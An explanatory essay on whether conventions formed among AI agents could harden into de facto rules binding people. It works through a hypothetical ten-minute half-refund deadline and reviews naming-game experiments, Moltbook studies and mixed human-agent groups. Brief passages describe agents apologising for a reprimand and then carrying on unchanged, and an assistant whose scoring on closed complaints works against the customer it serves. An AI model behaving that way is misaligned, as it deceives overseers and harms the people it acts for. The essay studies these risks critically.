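# When conventions formed by AI agents harden into de facto rules governing human affairs

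## What separates a convention, a norm and a rule

An AI agent is a software system, running on an AI model, that takes actions such as buying or negotiating on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents that deal with one another need shared practices, such as who makes the first offer, how long an offer stays open and what counts as the end of a dispute. These practices can form through repetition, without anyone decreeing them. Once enough agents follow them, people may have to follow them too, including people who never agreed to them. Whether this happens, and whether a court would enforce the result, are partly questions about software and partly much older questions about custom.

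Feedback is the property of agents that matters most here. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. A system that adapts to its surroundings can also come to match the behaviour of other systems around it.

Buying is the best-documented thing agents now do. Assistants such as Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Grok can find a product, enter the payment details and check out. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that screens online orders for fraud, put agents' orders in late November 2026 at 197 times their level in the previous year's peak season. That growth began from a tiny base. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million of agent-placed orders from Black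 Friday to Cyber Monday, about one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it handled over the same period a year earlier. When the card company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November, lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets, but Wahba reports that 23% of adults trust AI to handle a transaction. More people are willing to take its advice. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, reports that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's shopping. Shops also differ in whether they let agents in, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide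 to Open the Door* (2026).

These figures count purchases, not how often a shopper's agent haggles with a shop's agent, and they exclude trading, which van Duijn and colleagues treat as a separate application. On these numbers, agents' habits cannot yet bind many shoppers, but the growth rate is the reason to ask the question early.

In a hypothetical case, shopping assistants and shops' agents handle thousands of complaints about faulty goods, and over some months they come to close any complaint with a half refund unless someone answers it within ten minutes. No contract, shop policy or statute sets this deadline. A customer whose kettle is cracked complains to the shop herself the next day. The shop tells her that the matter is closed because the agents logged the fault on delivery, ten minutes passed, and half her money is already being refunded.

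### Conventions and the coordination game

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem, where people want their actions to fit together and must settle on one of several ways to do it. Greetings are the usual example, since a handshake works as well as a bow so long as both people do the same.

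The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces the idea with two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

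Suppose A thinks B will go to Luigi's with probability *p*. Going to Luigi's is then worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* to A, and going to Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*. So A should choose Luigi's whenever *p* is above one half, regardless of the food. If meeting by chance at Luigi's last week raises each diner's estimate above one half, both go back, and the second meeting raises their estimates further. Both going to Luigi's and both going to Fabio's are Nash equilibria, meaning neither diner can do better by switching alone.

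Lewis's full definition concerns a population whose members meet the same kind of situation again and again. A regularity R is a convention among them when all of the following hold, and when it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards):

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform to R.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
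4. Each person wants R to be universal, given that all the others, or all but one, already follow it.
5. Some rival regularity, which no one could follow at the same time as R, would have had the same support if people had been following that instead.

The fifth clause requires a convention to be arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also have worked. Eating has no such alternative, so it is not a convention.

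Parts of this fit software badly. Two purchasing agents probably don't have common knowledge of anything, and Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have argued against requiring it even for people. Tyler Burge objected to a related requirement, that participants must know of an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional because it came about by historical accident and they could have learned another with similar effort. His version suits agents better because it makes arbitrariness depend on the situation rather than on what the participants believe.

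The clause about similar rankings also causes problems once money is at stake. The refund case is closer to a variant of the dinner game in which each diner has a favourite restaurant. Suppose the agents can close complaints with a half refund after ten minutes, worth 2 to the shop's side and 1 to the customer's, or with a full refund after a day's review, worth 1 to the shop's side and 2 to the customer's. If they follow different procedures, the dispute stays open and both sides get 0. Let *p* now be the chance that the shop's agent will insist on the half refund. The customer's assistant does best to go along when *p* × 1 exceeds (1 − *p*) × 2, or when *p* is above two thirds. A practice can therefore be stable and still favour one side. The assistant's payoffs may also differ from the customer's, for example if its maker scores it on the number of complaints it closes, while the customer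 wants her money back.

A looser definition covers both people and AI agents. A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, even though another way would also have worked. An agent can expect this without conscious thought, and it counts as doing so if it would change its behavior when the agents it deals with changed theirs.

### When a convention becomes a norm

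A diner who goes to the wrong restaurant eats alone but has not wronged anyone. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor thought this a defect in Lewis's account, because people usually feel that one *should* keep to a convention. Lewis had anticipated this objection and argued that once a convention is in place, each person knows that the others expect and want her to conform, and she wants to herself, so other things being equal she ought to. People who see her break it will tend to reproach or distrust her, so conventions tend to become norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in theory keep up a convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone. That possibility is mostly theoretical for people, but it may well be the usual case among software agents.

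The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms by the kind of problem each solves. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, she places conventions in coordination games, where people most want to match what others do. Social norms belong to mixed-motive games, in which everyone could gain together but each person is tempted to take more. On her definition, a rule of behaviour is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population knows that the rule exists and applies to the situation, and prefers to follow it provided that they believe enough others follow it and enough others expect them to. Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that those who expect them to conform want them to, and are prepared to punish or reward them.

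The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect, shows how a norm can change a player's best choice. Bicchieri gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Someone who cares only about those numbers defects whatever the other player does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last, so her best reply is to do whatever the other player does. The norm turns the dilemma into a coordination game, and players will follow it only while each expects enough of the others to do so.

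Two features of this definition matter for how agents might affect people. First, a norm can be unpopular with the people who follow it. Bicchieri describes women who would rather not wear a veil but wear one because each believes the others think she should. Second, conformity to a norm depends on expectations about other people, so we can test for a norm by checking whether people would act the same way without those expectations. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so tooth-brushing is only a shared habit.

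Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, distinguish norms more simply, by the punishment that deviants may face, and then use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably. That is reasonable in a mathematical model of how practices spread, but it would hide the problem in the refund case, which depends largely on the move from "this is what agents do" to "this is what you should have done". The agents would have a norm if a shop's agent that reopened an old complaint could expect other agents to rate it lower or stop dealing with it.

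### Habits, rules and de facto rules

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in order to challenge the theory that law consists of the orders of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that habit cannot be the basis of law. If the members of a group go to the cinema on Saturday nights, they share a habit, but anyone who stays at home does nothing wrong. If the men of the group bare their heads in church, they treat a covered head as a fault, criticise any man who wears a hat, and generally accept that breaking with the practice is a good reason for the criticism.

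Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of rules. *Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2021), a defence of his view, reduces it to two conditions: enough members of a population regularly do something, and enough of them take this attitude towards it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the attitude as seeing the rule as a reason to obey it or to apply sanctions. Critics have raised difficult cases. Most people stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road and scold a child who does not, yet there is no rule about it. They scold because of the traffic, but for a rule to exist, the criticism has to appeal to the shared standard itself.

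By this measure, an agent that closes complaints after ten minutes without a reply has only a habit. The habit becomes a rule when somebody treats ten minutes as the standard and a late reply as a fault. A person can do this even if the practice began between machines, as when a clerk tells a customer that she should have answered in time.

A de facto rule is a practice that people must follow to get what they need, even though no lawmaker enacted it. It does not depend on anyone's approval. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. In his example, a man who hands over his money at gunpoint is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. The customer with the kettle is in a much milder version of the same position. The agents' ten-minute convention is a de facto rule for her, even if she thinks it unfair or has never heard of it.

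### Four steps from habit to law

For a practice among agents to end up binding people in law, four things would have to happen.

1. A convention forms. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly come to act alike, each because the others do.
2. It reaches people. The shop applies the ten minutes to a customer who had no part in settling them.
3. It becomes costly to leave. A shop that went back to reviewing each complaint by hand would have to handle every dispute outside the procedure that all the assistants now use.
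4. A court or regulator recognises it. A judge treats the ten minutes as a term of the sale, say, or a regulator writes them into guidance.

None of these necessarily follows from the one before. Many conventions among agents will presumably stay internal to their systems and never affect a customer, and courts require more than repetition to recognize a custom. The penalty for abandoning a practice is easy to underestimate, but it can sustain the practice even when a government opposes it. Ye and Zino give the example of footbinding in China. The Manchu government began trying to abolish it in 1665, but unbound feet made a woman less desirable as a bride, and in the rural north the great majority of women still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century. Families began to give it up in the 1910s, and within about thirty years it was gone.

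### Three origins of a shared practice

Agents can behave alike for different reasons, and a convention they formed themselves is only one of them. Such a convention forms when each agent adjusts to how the others it meets behave, until they act alike. Experiments with groups of agents try to observe this process.

Agents can also behave alike because they learned from the same material. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast older software agents, which followed programmed goals and plans, with current ones, which derive much of their behaviour from what a language model absorbed in training. That knowledge is opaque even to the people who build the agents. If the customer-service messages in the training data often offered a half refund, two assistants that run on the same model may both offer one on their first day, without having adjusted to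 anyone. Like Bicchieri's tooth-brushing example, this is a regularity but not a convention, although the customer would find it just as binding.

A company may also write the practice down as a protocol, a published technical specification of how programs exchange messages, permissions or payments. Bădică and colleagues discuss the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Other protocols cover shopping. In the week of 23 November 2026, a fifth of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a commerce protocol at checkout.

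A researcher could tell these apart in the refund case with fairly simple checks. If an assistant proposes half a refund on its first complaint, before it has dealt with any other agent, training is the likely source. If it starts with a different offer and drifts towards half as it meets agents that already offer half, the habit arose between them. If the ten-minute deadline is in the protocol's specification, someone chose to include it. Real cases will often be mixtures, since a protocol may provide a blank field for a deadline and leave the agents to fill it by habit. A customer who wants a protocol changed can ask its authors to publish a new version, but it is much less clear whom to ask about a habit that arose between the agents of a hundred different shops.

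## How AI agents settle on a shared convention

The best evidence that AI agents can form a convention by themselves comes from the naming game, a task much simpler than settling complaints. Two players each pick a name for the same thing and succeed if the names match. The game goes back to work by Luc Steels in the 1990s. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports experiments in which groups of AI agents played it. Every agent in a group ran on the same large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chatbots.

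### The naming game, round by round

Each group had 24 agents and a pool of ten single-letter names. For each game, a program drew two agents at random and had each pick a letter. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent's prompt, the text its model receives before answering, contained the rules, an instruction to maximise its own score, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order and a record of the agent's last five games. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group, so no agent had a reason to aim for agreement among all 24.

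An agent starts its first game with no history. If neither agent prefers any of the ten letters, they match one time in ten, so the average score is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points. An agent must match in a third of its games to break even.

Suppose there are only two letters, Q and M, and one agent picks Q while its partner picks M, so both lose 50 points. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 switched letters after a first failure 97.3% of the time and repeated the winning letter after a first success 99.4% of the time. So the first agent will probably try M next and its old partner will try Q, but each will now face a different partner. If a few more agents happen to hold one letter, that letter produces more matches. Agents keep it after each match, so it fills more and more of the five-game records.

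When agents chose among ten letters, several letters were about equally common at first, and then one took over the whole group. This happened by about round 15 in three of the four models, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. If a round means as many games as there are agents, as in the same team's later work, 15 rounds come to 360 games, or 30 per agent. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters. In theory, too, group size is not much of an obstacle. In the classical game, whose players follow fixed rules, the number of games needed grows with the 3/2 power of the group's size, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). Doubling the group therefore takes about 2.8 times as many games, but only about 1.4 times as many per agent.

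### A bias that no single agent shows

Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, although any letter would have served equally well. The favourites differed from model to model. Sometimes the agents preferred a letter from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly opened with A, and the group settled on A. Flint Ashery and colleagues also checked what agents picked from the ten letters with an empty record. Agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on Llama 2 showed no significant preference, yet their groups still had favourites. The team used the term "collective bias" to describe how a group tends to settle on one option even though its members show no preference when tested alone.

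In the game with Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with tossing a coin. It picked M 48.7% of the time on the second move, again too close to half to count as a preference, but 56.3% of the time on the third. By then agents have different histories, and the model responds differently to two histories that are identical except that the letters are swapped. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, picked M next in 84.8% of cases. With the letters swapped throughout that history, it picked Q in only 45.1%. M therefore gets slightly ahead, more agents encounter it in successful games, and its lead grows.

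Similarly, a shop could test each assistant on a new complaint, find no bias towards half refunds, and still see half refunds become the norm after the assistants have interacted for a while.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. To simulate large groups with less computation, they extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible history and gave those probabilities to simple simulated agents. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. Agents on Llama 3.1 leaned towards *straight* over *gay* when tested alone, but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. Chance also mattered less as groups grew. With GPT-4o and the words *White* and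 *African*, the share of groups that settled on *African* rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as group size increased. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and around 10,000 for another.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, describes a similar change as a crossover between two regimes. In the first, one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next, and chance decides which convention wins. In the second, weak biases add up and decide the outcome. The outcome should therefore be easier to predict in large populations than in small ones, but only for someone who has tested the population, since tests of a single agent can suggest the wrong result.

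The models in these experiments are old; Flint Ashery and colleagues used a version of Claude from June 2024. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports naming games with much newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers gave the agents no goal or points and told them only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing. Each group mixed a large, a medium and a small model from one family, and each agent's memory started out full of its own model's label.

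In all seven families, groups most often settled on the strongest model's label. Groups with only two models settled on the larger model's label in 81% of runs for Claude 5 and 67% for GPT-5, compared with 50% expected by chance. Groups that mixed three models of similar size from different families settled on each model's label in 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close to an even split. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the effect to how firmly a model sticks to the majority label in its memory. A larger model's agents keep giving the label they have seen most, even as other labels enter their records, so they influence the smaller models' agents more than the smaller models' agents influence them. If shopping agents behaved like this, the habits of the strongest model on the market would tend to spread, whether or not they were good for customers.

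### How few agents can overturn a convention

In the original experiment, groups generally kept a letter once they had agreed on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always chose a rival letter, to find the critical mass, the share of the population that must hold to a new convention before the rest switch. Experiments with people had put it at about 25%. In the LLM groups it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. The letter that a group favoured was harder to dislodge than the other one. Some Llama 3.1 groups that began with the less favoured letter as their convention abandoned it without any committed agents.

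A simple model shows why there is a tipping point and why it can move so far. Let *c* be the share of agents committed to the new name, and *x* the share of all current choices that are for the new name. Each uncommitted agent sees five choices, drawn independently from the population, and copies the majority. The chance that at least three of the five are for the new name is

*f*(*x*) = 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵

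and the new name's share in the next round is *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*x*).

Suppose 10% of agents are committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, so *x* starts at 0.10. Then *f*(*x*) is about 0.009, meaning fewer than one uncommitted agent in a hundred sees a majority for the new name. Its share rises to about 11% and stays there, so the old convention survives. With 25% committed, *f*(*x*) starts at about 0.10, so about one uncommitted agent in ten switches, which makes the new name more visible in the next round. Its share rises from 25% to 33%, 40%, 49%, 61%, 78% and 94%, and by the seventh round practically everyone uses it.

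The spread of the new name stalls wherever *x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*(*x*), or equivalently *c* = (*x* − *f*(*x*)) / (1 − *f*(*x*)). As *x* rises from the old convention, the right-hand side of the second equation peaks at about 0.165, when *x* is near 0.28. If more than about 16.5% of agents are committed, the spread doesn't stall and the new name takes over. In a group of 24 that means four agents, although luck would also matter in so small a group.

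LLM agents tend to copy what others have recently done. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) compared how well two rules predicted the choices of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rule that responds to partners' recent choices did better than one that repeats whatever has brought the agent the best results.

The simple model goes wrong mainly in treating the two names alike. If agents favour the new name and switch after two sightings out of five, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 3%. If they favour the old name and need four sightings out of five, the threshold is about 40%. A modest bias towards one name can therefore produce much of the range of thresholds that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured. The length of the record also matters, since the threshold is 11% when agents copy the majority of three choices instead of five.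 Real agents also remember games from before the minority arrived, and they occasionally try the other name unprompted, which can cause a weak convention to collapse by itself.

More recent measurements vary just as widely. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models that anyone can download and run. For seven of them, he could estimate the critical mass, meaning the share of agents needed to overturn a convention. It was 20% in two models and 30% or more in five, so none fell in the range of 21 to 25% found in people. In two other models, no minority he tried, up to 40%, overturned the convention.

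In all these groups any agent can meet any other, whereas in a market some firms deal with nearly everyone and most deal with a few. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent has a fixed set of contacts. The study reused the probabilities that Flint, Aiello and colleagues had extracted, so the underlying models are again older ones. For comparison, it also measured critical masses among 10,000 agents who could all meet. The table gives the median over the word pairs, leaving out conventions that collapsed on their own.

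| Model | To overturn the word the group prefers | To overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when Passaro and colleagues placed them at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. The 16% is close to the simple model's threshold only by coincidence, because it pools models and words that differ widely. A large marketplace's agents would hold some of the best-connected positions, since they deal with thousands of shops and customers. The shape of the network rarely changed which word won, though. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

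Networks can also keep a convention local. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert connected 16 agents so that each had three neighbours. In networks with tight clusters, pairs of agents matched in about nine games out of ten, but different clusters kept using different letters. Agents between clusters matched less often than others. Shoe shops and kettle shops could therefore have different complaint deadlines, and an assistant that dealt with both would have the most trouble matching the deadline others use.

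### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the original result might not be spontaneous. They argue that the experiment's code limits an agent's options to the matched name after a success, which would make it trivial that the agent picks that name again. Their main objection is data leakage. They argue that the models have read about such experiments in training and may simply reproduce the published outcome. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most of the models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. The models were less accurate at predicting how the game would end.

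In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game. To address the leakage claim, they asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. The textbook advice for two players is to keep using the first letter they match on. If 24 agents did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. They add that no remembered result explains why the favourite letter differs between models, or why a Llama 3.1 group would abandon a letter everyone already agrees on.

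Later experiments partly address both objections. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert offered their agents all ten letters in every game, and half of the runs were still down to three letters or fewer within about 200 games, so agents can converge without pruning. Leakage is harder to dismiss. In Bin Tareaf's first runs, six models agreed by game 50, the earliest his test could detect agreement. He had kept full records for five of them, and in each of the first 20 games the agents matched on the first name in the list, which they had all seen in the same order. When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, the same five models took 75 to 129 games to agree, but they all still ended on the same name. The models evidently shared a preference for that name wherever it stood in the list, but they needed some interaction to act on it.

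The models evidently shared a bias toward that name, regardless of its position in the list, but it affected their choices only after some interaction.

This is close to the case of two assistants that both offer half a refund on their first day because they run on the same model. It does not describe the original experiment, where the lists were in random order from the start and early matches were rare. Knowledge of coordination games may well explain why LLM agents try to match each other, but it does not explain which letter wins, and a customer who has to live with the convention cares about its content. It is still unclear whether agents would converge in a situation that resembles nothing in their training. Minegishi and colleagues removed the points and the goal and still saw agreement, but having players repeatedly label the same thing is also a familiar set-up in the literature.

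### Complaints and recurring posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post, while people can only read. It opened in January 2026, and researchers have used it to look for norms outside the laboratory. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected its first month of activity, covering 148,335 agents and just over a million posts. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. At least one group did in 130 of the communities (68.8%).

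Feng and colleagues used a wave of spam to study objections. Agents had begun to trade a token called mbc-20 by posting short blocks of machine-readable code, which made up 96% of all posts on 9 February. In communities devoted to other subjects, 886 posts discussed the trading, and 305 of them (34%) were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the spam without having received any.

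Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied a smaller sample of 14,490 agents, 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18.4% of posts as instructions to act, and these drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did. But they classified by keyword, counting a post as an instruction if it contained a word such as "use" or "run", and a reply as enforcement if it contained one such as "risky". This method can't distinguish a rebuke from a reply that merely discusses the risks of a command.

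It is also unclear how much of this the agents worked out among themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write files that set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also got round the site's check that users are agents and ran spam campaigns there. In Feng and colleagues' data, 85.6% of agents took part in only one community, so posts within a community could be similar simply because owners with similar files sent their agents to it.

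Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, doubt that Moltbook's agents socialise at all. By then the site had more than two million registered agents. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilised, but individual posts stayed as varied as before, and agents did not adapt to the other agents they dealt with or to the votes they received. No agent kept a leading position for long. Li and colleagues call this interaction without influence. Feng and colleagues had reported that agents did respond to votes, posting more after their most popular post and moving further from their declared interests. The two teams used different measures, and neither could remove votes to test their effect.

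### Norms or only regularities

Switching something off is what Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose. They want a definition of a norm that does not depend on human psychology, and they offer tests that a researcher could run on any group of agents:

1. Does behaviour in the group become more uniform?
2. If agents lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the uniformity disappear?
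3. If the group starts again under similar conditions, can it settle on something different?

A shared habit fails the second test if each agent would have learned it alone. The third test is meant to exclude cases in which agents push each other towards the only possible outcome. The paper's example is the race between trading firms for faster connections, which always ends at the fastest speed the technology allows.

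Under this definition, the naming game produces a norm because agents converge, they affect each other's scores, and different runs end on different letters. Collective bias weakens the third condition. Above the group sizes that Flint and colleagues found, the condition fails because every run ends on the same word. Anagnou and Salge accept that the same practice can therefore be a norm in a small population and not in a large one. Lewis's account of convention handles this better. His test is whether a rival practice would have held if everyone had been following it, and Flint and colleagues found that in some cases the losing word would have. By this test, a ten-minute deadline can be arbitrary even if agents were likely to settle on it.

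Anagnou and Salge centre their argument on a larger gap in the experiments. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the agents a reason to conform by awarding points. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may be instructed to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the seller's agent, and neither aim comes with a score. The naming game cannot show which conventions would form among thousands of such agents.

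Their use of "norm" is also broader than Bicchieri's or Hart's. In the naming game, both players lose the same 50 points for a mismatch, so an agent that departs from the common letter loses no more than the one that keeps to it, and nobody blames it for departing. The common letter is therefore a convention in the sense of the dinner game. The complaints on Moltbook look more like disapproval, but an agent that objects to a cluttered feed may have no rule in mind, like the parent who scolds a child because of the traffic. Pricing algorithms are probably the clearest case of artificial agents that penalise deviants. In simulations, they have learned to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary price war.

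Anagnou and Salge warn that LLM agents may respond to a reprimand by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before, so researchers have to measure agents' behaviour. They suggest replaying the logs of working systems with the means of reward and punishment removed. In the refund case, that would mean removing the ratings that shops' agents and assistants give each other and checking whether complaints still close after ten minutes.

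## How people come to follow conventions set by AI agents

People could come to follow agents' conventions through imitation or selection. Someone who deals with agents every day may pick up their habits. Agents that choose among sellers or job applicants may favour those who already do things the agents' way, so the rest must adapt or lose out. Researchers have tested both routes, but with descriptions of shapes, products and careers rather than conventions like the refund deadline.

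### Describing a shape in mixed groups

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of imitation, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Each session had 24 players, some of them people and others agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a mid-sized model that can read images. All the players saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a program paired the players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Both players in a pair then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were.

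The score came from software that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. People earned up to 2 yuan a round for close matches and lost up to 1 for poor ones. They knew any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group. Chen and colleagues used the same software to measure how similar all 24 descriptions were in the last round.

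| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with three and with 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different descriptions. The surviving words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the groups with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in those with 18. A language model rated how much each final description likened the figure to something real, from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. In every group with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' opening descriptions than agents moved towards the people's. With only three agents, the agents seemed to move further, but that difference could be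 due to chance.

Agents influenced the group's wording before they influenced its ideas. When agents made up a third of the group, Chen and colleagues attribute 60.7% of the final vocabulary to them, on a measure adjusted for group size so that 50% means equal influence per member. Grouping descriptions by meaning instead gives the agents a share of about 36%, though that share reached 100% in the group with 18 agents. The equivalent in the refund case would be customers adopting the agents' names for types of fault well before accepting the agents' deadline.

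### Why the agents' wording spread

Chen and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the agents shared a starting vocabulary. They all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than people's. They also changed their sentences less from round to round. In the group with 18 agents, a person met an agent in about 31 of the 40 rounds and kept seeing much the same sentence from different partners. In the group with three agents, a person met an agent in about five rounds.

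The other cause is people's growing conformity. After the game, each person reviewed nine rounds, guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Believing that the partner was an AI lowered the rating by 0.46 points, but the rating rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation closer the sentence was to the group's average description. As agents fill a group, the average moves towards their wording, so even someone who dislikes machine-written descriptions has more reason to use them. In the group with 18 agents, the reluctance to copy an AI reversed, yet people agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. Bicchieri's veil example has the same pattern.

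The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for a shared vocabulary. It rests on what people said they would adopt, and the group with 18 agents contained only six people. The influence of the group's average also did not increase significantly with the number of agents.

Chen and colleagues changed the agents in three further sessions, each with eight agents. When agents were prompted to imitate their partners, agreement hardly changed, but the ratio of their influence on meaning to their influence on wording fell by 43%. When they were prompted to keep to their own wording, agreement dropped by another 9.6% and that ratio more than doubled. Stubborn agents therefore made it harder for the group to agree but had more influence over which ideas survived. When Chen and colleagues swapped in a smaller model from the same family, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.725. They think the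 smaller model could not keep its wording consistent, which left people free to converge among themselves. This fits the naming games of Minegishi and colleagues, in which the larger models' labels tended to prevail.

All these figures come from one session per condition. The significance tests compare individual players, but players in a session influence one another, so a few chance matches early on could shift the whole group. In the all-agent naming games, identical groups often ended on different letters. Repeated sessions would be needed to establish that agreement dips when agents make up a third or half of a group. The increase in the agents' influence is more credible because it was steady across four groups.

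### Pairs of people and agents

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs a harder task. One player described a tangram and the other had to pick it out of a grid of ten. Each pair played 50 rounds, five for each figure. After each round, both players learned whether the choice was right and then swapped roles. The agents ran on GPT-5.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first ten rounds | Accuracy at the end | Words per description |
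|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two agents | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and an agent | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

Pairs of a person and an agent improved a little but were still wrong about three times in ten. People tended to name a figure after something it resembled, such as an ice skater, while agents listed shapes and angles. People often proposed a short name that the agent didn't adopt. When an agent described a figure to a person, it was not significantly more likely to reuse its last description if that had worked than if it had failed.

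Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, but mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs. The researchers suggest that partners must see the figures in similar ways to begin with, and that changing the style of the messages can't make them do so.

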